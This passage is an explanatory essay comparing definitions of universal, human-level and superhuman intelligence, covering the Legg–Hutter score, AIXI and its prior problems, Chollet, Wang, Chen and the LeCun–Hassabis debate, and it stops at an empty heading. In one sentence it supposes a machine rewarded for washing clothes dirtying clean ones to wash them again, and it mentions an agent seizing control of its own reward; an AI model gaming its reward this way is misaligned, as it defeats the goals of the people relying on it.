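# Universal, Superhuman and Human-Level Intelligence: Definitions, Overlaps and Combined Agents

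## What is meant by universal, superhuman and human-level intelligence?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use "intelligence" to mean the general ability to solve problems. A person can solve many kinds of problems, including some that nobody prepared them for, while a chess engine solves only one kind. Three terms describe how far this ability extends. Universal intelligence is competence across every problem that a computer program could in principle pose. Human-level intelligence is competence about equal to that of people, and superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, is competence far beyond theirs. Researchers have not settled on definitions of these terms, partly because they have not agreed on what intelligence is.

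### Agents, tasks and profiles

Most formal work starts with an *agent* that acts on an *environment*. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. The environment returns observations and a *reward*, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Rewards replace instructions because dogs and most machines can't understand a goal explained in words.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the idea with a game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will come up. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to guess "one" every round, which wins an average of 50 cents. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds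 and one head in 18%. A player who still guesses "one" then averages 18 cents, while a player who keeps count and switches to "two" soon averages close to 81 cents.

A *task* is a problem or environment in which someone can score an agent's performance. The game with fair coins is one task and the game with biased coins is another. An agent's *capability profile* is the list of its scores, one for each task. The player who never changes the guess scores 50 and 18, and the player who counts scores nearly 50 and nearly 81. Psychologists have long worked with such lists. David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, wanted each test to yield a profile of the person's performance in different areas as well as a single overall score.

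### What the experts' definitions have in common

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 70-odd definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They include "the capacity to acquire capacity" and the psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter identified three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into one definition: intelligence measures how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

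Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence deliberately omits reasoning, memory and language. They treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and a machine might produce the same effect with capacities that people lack.

The collection is weaker evidence of agreement among experts than it looks. Legg and Hutter do not count how many definitions share each feature. In *Universal Intelligence* they derive the same sentence from just ten definitions, which they grouped together for their similar perspective. Other entries fit less well. One psychologist equated intelligence with abstract thinking, another with "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Legg and Hutter reply that "abstract thinking" and "knowledge" are as hard to define as intelligence. This is a fair objection to the clarity of those definitions, but it does not show that the psychologists had goals and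 environments in mind.

The phrase "wide range" is also imprecise, since everyone can interpret "wide" differently. Chen (2026) makes the same criticism of words such as "broad" and "complex" in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, which compares six definitions.

### Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet finds two ideas in Legg and Hutter's sentence, skill ("achieving goals") and flexibility ("a wide range of environments"). He argues that skill is only the product of intelligence, and that intelligence itself is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Any measurement of it has to specify a scope of tasks and account for the system's *priors* (the knowledge it starts with), its *experience* (how much practice it gets) and the *generalization difficulty* (roughly, how far the test departs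 from the practice). If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks they could not have known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

This accounting is needed because a developer can raise a system's skill at a task by giving it more practice data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores the right action for every situation it has met and, in a new situation, copies the action from the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice data, such a table could play any video game well. More data on one game would improve its play at that game but not its ability to learn another.

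Chollet's formal model makes the same separation. During training, the intelligent system produces a "skill program", a frozen version of its ability at one task. During evaluation, the skill program responds to new situations without further involvement from the system that produced it.

The *ARC-AGI* series of tests grew out of this definition. In the latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AI system enters an interactive environment it has not seen before, and its score depends on how many actions it needs to complete each level. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of competing definitions of human-level AI, warns that the test may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence.

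Chen also objects that children learn faster than adults in many respects, so on this definition human intelligence would decline with age. Chen takes the definition to assume unlimited data and computing power, but this misreads Chollet, who counts experience precisely because unlimited data can hide a lack of intelligence. Chen's more serious objection is that which of two students learns more efficiently can depend on when they are tested. One may learn the first 90% of a subject quickly and then stall, while the other starts slowly but overtakes the first.

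### Wang: adaptation under scarcity

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, also separates intelligence from skill, but in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* he defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system has limited processing power. It works in real time, so new tasks may arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, meaning that its tasks can have any content. No method can guarantee a correct answer under these conditions, so the system has to use its past experience to guess what will work and decide where to direct its limited effort.

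Wang treats fixed ability as the opposite of intelligence, and calls it instinct in animals and computation in computers. A fixed ability may well be better in a stable environment, where an instinctive system is usually simpler and more efficient than an intelligent one.

Wang therefore rejects any definition of intelligence as a set of solved problems. If every problem counts, all computing is AI, and if only the problems that machines cannot yet solve count, each one drops off the list as soon as a machine solves it. Trying every possibility in turn also solves many problems perfectly, but most people do not call it intelligent. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes skill from intelligence mathematically. If S(t) is a system's problem-solving ability at time t, skill is S(t) and intelligence is closer to its rate of change, S′(t). This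 rate is zero for an ordinary program and roughly constant for a system that never stops adapting. In a typical machine-learning system, it is positive during training and then falls towards zero.

Chen objects that definitions based on adaptation are too broad because they include viruses that infect several species, tardigrades that survive freezing, and birds that migrate largely by instinct. Wang's definition mostly avoids this problem because it covers only changes that an individual makes during its lifetime in response to its own experience. But it does not provide a ready test. No fixed set of problems can establish how intelligent a system is, because a system trained for those problems may have learned nothing else.

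Wang acknowledges the overlap with Chollet, but they differ mainly in their standard of comparison. Chollet wants to measure machines against human intelligence, on tasks people can do and with the knowledge people are born with. Wang wants a concept that also covers animals, groups and extraterrestrials, and considers Chollet's original puzzles too dependent on vision.

### The chess program

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov. Whether Deep Blue was intelligent depends on the definition. It was if intelligence is "the ability to solve hard problems", as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky put it. By Legg and Hutter's standard it had very little intelligence, because it succeeded in one environment and failed in practically all others. They note that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would remain a formidable player, while Deep Blue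 would be useless until its engineers intervened. For Chollet, the intelligence belonged to those engineers, and the program was a record of their thinking, no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. For Wang, Deep Blue had skill but no intelligence, because its ability never changed.

Suppose the engineers build a program that can learn any board game from millions of practice games, then freeze it. It would score higher than Deep Blue on Legg and Hutter's measure because it succeeds in more environments, and practice completed before the test would not lower its score. Chollet would count every practice game against it and might still rate it low. Wang would say it had some capacity to learn during training and none after the freeze.

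A person's skill at chess is good evidence of the ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing the game. A machine, however, can play chess well without being able to learn.

### The three categories

*Universal intelligence* is competence, or the ability to acquire it, across all computable tasks, which are those whose rules a computer program could carry out. Most of these tasks would seem pointless to a person, such as predicting the output of some arbitrary rule for shuffling symbols. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that Legg and Hutter apply the word "universal" both to the wide range of environments and to the agent, which may be a human or a machine. Their measure, a weighted sum of an agent's expected rewards over all computable environments, is universal in both senses. Even a fly could have a score on this measure, so having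 a score does not mean an agent is close to universal intelligence.

*Human-level* intelligence means performing about as well as a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks. AI of this kind is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter, for example, describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every such definition depends on a choice about which abilities matter, and that researchers often present this choice as technical.

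The choice of definition affects whether today's AI systems count as having human-level intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February 2026, argues that they are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Johnson reports for the University of California that these standards include conversation, olympiad medals and PhD-level problem solving. Someone who uses Wang's definition could accept all of those results and still ask whether the systems keep adapting after training.

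*Superintelligence* is intelligence far above that of humans in virtually all domains of human interest. Deep Blue was superhuman only at chess, so it was not a superintelligence.

### Four distinctions

Whether a system is narrow or general depends on how many tasks it can handle, and a general system may handle all of them badly. Legg and Hutter describe a very simple agent that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments where Deep Blue could do nothing. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it as more intelligent than Deep Blue.

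Being able to do something is also different from being able to learn it. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 points per round and stick to it, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2 points, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the explorer has 36 points and the other agent has about 90. The explorer catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. Most intelligence tests are "static". They measure what a person knows and can solve now, so a fast learner with little schooling may do poorly. In a "dynamic" test, the examiner gives feedback after each problem and watches how the person improves. Dynamic tests take more of the examiner's time and are less well established.

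A human-level system gets results about as good as a person's, while a human-like system has the same pattern of strengths, weaknesses and errors as people, whatever its level. Wang compares this to the difference between flying, as an aeroplane does, and flying like a bird. Wang's reasoning program, NARS, reproduces several well-known human biases, which makes it human-like in that respect whether or not it reasons as well as a person. An intelligent extraterrestrial, by contrast, would probably fail the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Not everyone uses "human-like" this way. Chollet applies it to a system that can learn the same range of tasks as people.

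Finally, an agent may be better than another on average without being better at everything. One agent *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. In the coin game, the player who keeps count will sometimes mistake a lucky streak for a bias and abandon the right guess. Suppose this player averages 48 cents with fair coins and 78 with biased ones, while the player who always guesses "one" averages 50 and 18. If both kinds of coin count equally, the counting player has a much higher average, 63 cents to 34, but does not dominate because it does worse with fair coins. If fair coins made up more than about 97% of the total weight, the player who never adapts would have the higher average. Dominance does not depend on how the tasks are weighted, but in many pairs of agents neither dominates the other.

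Intelligence does not guarantee success in a particular environment. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Legg and Hutter, notes that an intelligent agent may not be the best in any specific environment, particularly before it has had time to learn. *Universal Intelligence* gives an example in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Answering "yes" wins the note, except in the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who says it. By then a sensible player will have noticed the pattern and will say "yes", but a less intelligent player who has missed it might say "no" and survive.

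## Can intelligence be defined for every possible agent?

Legg and Hutter's verbal definition of intelligence doesn't specify which environments count or how much each one matters. Their formal version counts every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simple ones more weight than complicated ones. The result is a single number, the Legg–Hutter score, which exists in principle for any agent, even a program that only prints the digits of a mathematical constant.

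### Building the score

The environment sends an observation o₁ and a reward r₁, the agent replies with an action a₁, and the exchange repeats. The resulting string, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…, is the *history*. An agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. In the game with two fair coins, for example, μ rewards a guess of "one head" with probability ½ and a guess of "none" or "two" with probability ¼. The description does not depend on how the agent works inside.

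An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect. In an endless game this total could be infinite, so it has to be limited, usually by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it comes ten steps later and about 0.004 after a hundred steps, so the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter reject a fixed horizon because some task will always need a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They instead allow only environments where the total reward can never exceed 1. The value V of agent π in environment μ is then the expected sum of all its rewards, a number between 0 and 1.

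Under this rule, each environment sets how much early rewards matter compared with late ones. The score includes both a coin game that offers ½ for a correct guess in the first round, ¼ in the second and so on, and one that offers a thousandth of a point per round for a thousand rounds. In the first game, about 97% of the possible reward is gone after five rounds, so counting heads gains the player little. The second game lasts long enough for the player to learn.

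Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out environments that no computer could simulate. Some of those have no finite description, so nobody could test an agent in them, and most have no structure for an agent to learn. Only an environment's probabilities have to be computable, so a coin toss qualifies even though nobody can compute how a particular toss will land. Legg and Hutter argue that all known physics qualifies too, including quantum theory and chaotic systems.

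The number of environments is still infinite, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. If simple environments have more weight than complex ones, an agent that reasons by Occam's razor does best on average.

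To measure simplicity they use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print a zero in a loop. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will produce them. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight. The score, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the sum over all computable environments:

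Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Complexity here is different from difficulty. An environment with intricate inner workings is complex, but it is very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter check that the formula gives better agents higher scores by comparing a series of simple agents. The agent that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards reacts only to its latest observation, so it misses the pattern in a game that rewards alternating between "up" and "down". An agent whose table covers the last two steps finds the pattern. Both agents do badly on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives more than five times the reward for two steps of rest. An agent that plans two steps ahead climbs the slide. Each of these improvements raises the score.

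### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a possible description of the world and gives each the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation it revises the weights by Bayes' rule, so environments that made the observation likely gain weight and those that ruled it out drop to zero. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. After seeing 2, 4, 6, 8, it would give a high probability to 10 as the next number and a small one to 58. It has no separate rule for exploration and tries an unfamiliar action only when the information is likely to add more reward later than the attempt gives up now.

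No agent has a higher score than AIXI, because AIXI maximises the average that the score measures. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, states that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. Suppose a safe opens only to one 20-digit code and pays a reward when it opens. AIXI has to search for the code, while an agent with the code built in opens the safe at once but can't open a safe with any other code.

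AIXI is also a method of learning, so a fair comparison is between AIXI and an untrained learning system, or between a trained system and AIXI after it has seen the same training data. Even then, a large neural network may do better than AIXI on some benchmarks. AIXI is certain to overtake it only as the set of benchmarks grows towards all computable tasks.

### How the weights decide the ranking

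How two agents compare can depend heavily on the weights given to each environment. For example, if there are only three environments, a specialist might earn 1.0 in environment A and 0.2 in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Weight if complexities are 2, 3, 5 | Weight if complexities are 5, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
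| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/32 | 1/4 |

With complexities of 2, 3 and 5, the specialist scores 0.250 + 0.025 + 0.006, or about 0.281, and the generalist scores about 0.244. The specialist scores higher overall although it does worse in two of the three environments. Reversing the complexities lowers the specialist's score to about 0.106 and leaves the generalist's at 0.244, although neither agent has changed. The specialist scores higher whenever environment A has more than half of the total weight, and the reversal cuts A's share from 62% to 8%.

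The score therefore depends on success in simple environments rather than on breadth as such. Deep Blue's score is low partly because a program that encodes the rules of chess is fairly long.

### Which universal machine?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore relative to a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translating program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes a string's complexity by at most a constant number of bits. For a string whose shortest program is a billion bits long, a constant of 100 bits is negligible. In the Legg–Hutter score, however, most of the weight belongs to environments with very short programs, and 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, while the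 reversal in the example needed only 3 bits.

In 2007 Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that no general theorem supports this expectation. AIXI's initial beliefs also come from a universal machine, and the paper proved that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI behave absurdly. Some machines produce what Leike and Hutter call a *dogmatic prior*.

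Such a prior can be built from any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. The prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. An agent that follows the policy never learns whether it is in this environment, because it observes the same things either way. If the prior puts about 99% of its weight on this environment, deviating can earn at most about 0.01 in expectation, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. If the policy predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI follows it and does worse than random guessing. The construction fails only if AIXI considers nothing beyond the next reward.

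Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an AIXI with a limited lifetime. The first bits of each program scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment, so on average no action makes any difference and every policy looks equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, from acting.

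The same constructions undermine the score. For any policy a computer could follow, including doing nothing, some universal machine gives it a score very close to the maximum. For any given AIXI, another machine gives it a score near zero by putting 99.9% of the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever.

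Nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural, so it is hard to rule these ones out, even if they seem contrived. The one behind the indifference prior, for example, has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime, and it stops working if the lifetime is extended. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but found that the procedure never produces a stable ranking. Another suggestion is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short translating programs. Someone would have to choose the standard machine, and the rule may not exclude much. For a dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.01, the bad machine can imitate the good one with 7 extra bits. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the lengths of the descriptions of the standard machine and the dogma, and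 a dogma such as "do nothing" has a short description.

This problem affects ordinary prediction less. A predictor sees the correct answer whatever it guessed, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of mistakes, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of what it did. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour correctly but may never learn what other behaviour would have earned. This weakens an earlier claim by Legg and Hutter, who cited proofs that AIXI reaches optimal performance wherever a general agent can, including in "bandit" problems, where the agent chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can stay for ever at any slot machine that pays something. A guarantee still holds for a Bayesian agent that considers only a certain class of environments in which every situation can recur, provided it looks further and further ahead.

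More exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Another agent, BayesExp, approaches the best achievable performance on average over time, whatever machine supplies its prior, but it does so by taking actions that it already expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet its standard by entering an inescapable trap, where the best achievable performance may be very poor and very easy to reach. Exploration improves only the agent, and the weights in the score still come from a machine that somebody has to choose.

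Dominance would compare agents without weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. If two agents act differently after some history, one computable environment reproduces that history and then gives reward forever after the first agent's choice and never after the second's, while another does the opposite. Every ranking of agents over the full set of environments therefore depends on weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", though it may still serve as a gold standard.

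### A score nobody can calculate

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, so nobody can calculate the score exactly or build AIXI. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to serve as a practical test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every kind, but people test for many kinds and accept that a deeper pattern could remain. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all.

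A practical test might generate random programs, use them as environments, and weight the agent's results by the lengths of the programs. It could also replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable alternative, such as Leonid Levin's measure, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already uses Levin's measure to grade sequence puzzles. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has complexity 9 and continues with "m", while "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" has complexity 14 and continues with "d". The test gave intuitively reasonable results when people took it, but it measures only prediction, since the test-taker's actions don't affect what comes next.

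Chen doubts that sampling can work, because nobody can list all environments and the ones in the test will always differ from the ones outside it. Examinations are useful despite this limitation, but the problem is greater here because the sample has to represent an infinite set of environments whose weights are disputed. According to Genewein and colleagues, some algorithms can in principle approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

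A related objection is that the score doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. An agent that answers in a second and one that needs a billion years of computation for each move get the same score if they make the same moves. This conflicts with Wang's view that intelligence is about coping with limited resources. Legg and Hutter argue that including such limits in the definition is either unnecessary or wrong. If every real agent has limited resources, the definition need not mention them, and if a new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They think the amount of computation used belongs in a separate measure, the efficiency of intelligence.

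The score penalises slow learning, because an agent loses rewards while it learns. But it doesn't distinguish an agent that learns from one whose actions were stored in advance. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that follows a table of AIXI's first k actions, then repeats one arbitrary action for ever, can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score if k is large enough, since rewards in the distant future add very little. Such a table exists mathematically, though no general method could fill it in. Legg and Hutter don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, provided it succeeds. Their position is consistent, but anyone who shares Chollet's concern with where a skill came from will need a different measure.

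### Rewards and goals

Critics also object to the use of reward. Chen argues that a single number cannot represent goals that do not substitute for each other, such as food and sleep. People also value the same reward differently. In the marshmallow experiment, children could have more marshmallows if they waited, but a child who dislikes marshmallows has no reason to wait. A machine rewarded for washing clothes might dirty clean ones to wash them again.

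Chen also argues that reward-based definitions favour greed, because a greedy agent always takes the most it can get at each moment. This does not apply to the Legg–Hutter score, which counts the total reward over the whole interaction. A greedy agent would stay at the bottom of the slide and miss the larger total. Chen anticipates this answer and objects that a good total may be due to luck. That is a reasonable worry about one child in one marshmallow test, but luck has little effect on an average over a huge number of environments.

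Legg and Hutter concede part of the point. They agree that rewards do not come from the universe, and that people interpret events as good or bad inside their own heads. But an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They say that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that monitors the environment and rewards the agent, and that they treat this system as part of the environment for convenience.

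*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces reward with a *utility function*, which the agent uses to assign a value to the entire history. Environments produce only observations. The function must be continuous, roughly meaning that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same value. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. This version of AIXI can pursue many goals that a running total of rewards does not capture.

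However, it does not tell an examiner what a particular agent wants. In Chen's example, a person and a program play a puzzle game. The program tries to maximise its score, while the person may give up some points to have more fun. If the examiner counts points, the person looks less capable than they are. Using the person's own utility function would help only if someone could find out what it is.

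### Occam's razor

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, criticises the weights. Manski has long argued against appeals to Occam's razor, and the paper extends his case to Legg and Hutter. Dominitz and Manski welcome the attempt to define intelligence as performance across many environments, but know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. Scientists find both, since elementary particles form galaxies and single cells form mammals. Dominitz and Manski also find the word "simplicity" too vague to support the argument, and quote Milton Friedman's admission that the choice among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well is "to some extent arbitrary". Statisticians can justify preferring simple models because such models tend to generalise better from limited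 data, but as Dominitz and Manski point out, that argument does not assume that the truth is simple.

Kolmogorov complexity avoids the objection of vagueness because it is exact once someone has chosen a universal machine, but that choice is arbitrary.

Legg and Hutter have a better reply to the claim that there is no reason to favour simplicity. Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight if the weights must add up to a finite total. Only finitely many environments have descriptions below any given length, so the weights must eventually shrink towards zero as descriptions get longer. They think this is also why their score escapes the No Free Lunch theorem, which assumes equal weights. The argument supports only a very weak form of Occam's razor. It does not show that the weight should halve with each bit, or that an environment of complexity 2 deserves more weight than one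 of complexity 5. Any finite set of environments can still be ranked by weight in any order, and the example of the specialist and the generalist needed only three environments.

Dominitz and Manski prefer standard decision theory. A decision maker specifies the possible states of the world, discards every action that another action dominates, and chooses among the rest by some reasonable rule. They stress that no such rule is best in all states. If the states are all the computable environments and the choice is between whole policies, Leike and Hutter's result means that no policy is dominated, so none can be discarded. The decision maker must therefore start with a narrower set of states, which Dominitz and Manski expect in any case. Their approach avoids an unsupported claim about which worlds are likely, but it gives up the single scale on which Legg and Hutter wanted to place every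 agent.

### Tasks no one will meet

Most computable environments have nothing to do with anyone's life, so an agent might gain points on the Legg–Hutter score by mastering arbitrary symbol games and lose points for being adapted to the actual world. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much better than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They accept this because they want the measure to be fair to every kind of agent, and a test made of human tasks would measure similarity to humans.

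Genewein and colleagues discuss two ways to make the score more relevant. The first is to count only tasks of current or future human interest, but a strict limit of this kind would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. The second is to keep every computable task and choose a universal machine on which the interesting ones have short programs. The score's dependence on the machine, which was a defect, then becomes a way to express what matters. However, the score can no longer be called neutral, because two examiners with different interests would choose different machines and could rank the same agents in opposite orders.

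### Defining intelligence through prediction

Chen's own proposal drops the sum over environments. The Extended Predictive Hypothesis (2026) defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Prediction alone is not enough, because few people call a weather-forecasting system intelligent even though it predicts well. A purely predictive definition would also rate two people as equally intelligent if both foresaw rain but only one took an umbrella.

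Chen divides prediction into two kinds. *Spontaneous* prediction is slow and needs no outside trigger. The agent uses knowledge and reasoning to simulate what might happen, and revises the probabilities as information arrives, as when someone plans a route through an unfamiliar city. *Reactive* prediction is fast, relies on recognising patterns, and stops when the event that triggered it is over, as when someone catches a pen rolling off a table. The ability to benefit, which Chen calls "gainability", also has two parts: thinking of possible actions in a situation, and judging how good the resulting states would be. For example, if two people predict a good olive harvest, one might use less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and rents them out at harvest time. The second person has more gainability, although their predictions are equally accurate.

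AIXI has a similar structure, in that it predicts using a weighted set of environments and then chooses the action it expects to bring the most reward. Its failures support Chen's decision to require both abilities. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour accurately but still does badly, because it never tries anything better.

The proposal avoids incomputability. Chen wants to test people and machines in *microworlds*, which are simulated settings where the examiner controls what the subject sees and can speed up time. To test a laundry robot, the examiner would vary the amount of washing, the forecast and the actual weather, and ask the robot when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in. The examiner would then measure how wet the clothes are. Anyone could run this test, but it would only show how well the robot handles laundry, and a wider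 claim would need more microworlds.

The examiner would then have to decide which microworlds to include and how often to use each. If the specialist and the generalist from the earlier example faced three microworlds equally often, the generalist would win by 0.60 to 0.47. If more than half of the trials took place in the world where the specialist does best, the specialist would win. The ranking still depends on weights, even without a universal machine, and nobody has specified them. Chen also gives no formula for combining prediction with gainability, so if one agent predicts better and another benefits more, the definition does not determine which is more intelligent.

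Chen's proposal also has the problem with rewards. Whether someone has benefited depends on what they value, and Chen admits that this makes gainability partly subjective. An observer who believes that licking a wound helps it heal will call the behaviour intelligent, while one who expects an infection will not. Chen deals with this in the microworlds by giving people and machines the same target, but this makes the same assumption about shared rewards that Chen criticises in reward-based definitions. The proposal does handle luck better, because a benefit counts only if it follows from a prediction, but the examiner then has to find out what the subject predicted as well as what it did.

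The hypothesis partly accounts for computing resources, since tests of reactive prediction would allow little time and only one attempt. It does not count energy or hardware, though, so a huge computer that answers quickly would not be penalized. Manski's criticism applies less here, because the definition does not claim that simple worlds are more probable, and the examiner compares each prediction with what actually happens. The subject still needs some reason to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and must decide for itself whether to trust Occam's razor.

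The proposal does best on relevance, because Chen wants the microworlds to resemble the places where people will use the system. This also makes it less universal than its name suggests. It can describe any agent that predicts and has preferences, but it can compare two agents only in worlds that suit both, with a goal they share. Chen concludes that today's widely used AI agents are not intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. Yet Genewein and colleagues report that AI has moved a 500,000-line software project from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which is hard to explain as a series of quick reactions. Chen's criteria are too loose to settle this disagreement, because they set no threshold for either ability.

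## Are humans general intelligences or broad specialists?

People are the usual model of a general intelligence, but they would fail in most of the computable environments that count towards the Legg–Hutter score. Some AI researchers conclude that human intelligence is only broad specialisation. Others think people can learn almost anything, given enough time. Two of the best-known researchers in the field argued about this publicly in December 2025.

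### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reports both remarks in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

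LeCun's main example was chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the speed and memory to search a large tree of possible moves. He returns to the subject in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in which he says that if human intelligence were general, a $30 gadget could not beat people at chess. He adds that mathematicians once made careers out of filling in tables of logarithms, which computers now do far better.

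LeCun argues that human intelligence is specialised. He reasons that evolution gave people the abilities that helped them survive, that people do badly at many other tasks that machines do easily, and that an intelligence with such large gaps is not general. He also argues mathematically, from the "No Free Lunch" theorems, that no intelligence can be completely general.

Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns, but he calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also argues that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation, so he concludes that brains are "extremely general". He finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting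 and gathering.

Chess is weak evidence for either side. Losing to a machine shows only that people are not the best at chess, and a general agent need not be the best at anything. To show that humans are specialists, LeCun needs examples of tasks that people cannot learn to do even moderately well. Many people developed chess over a long time, so its invention is weaker evidence of what a single brain can do.

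### The written reply

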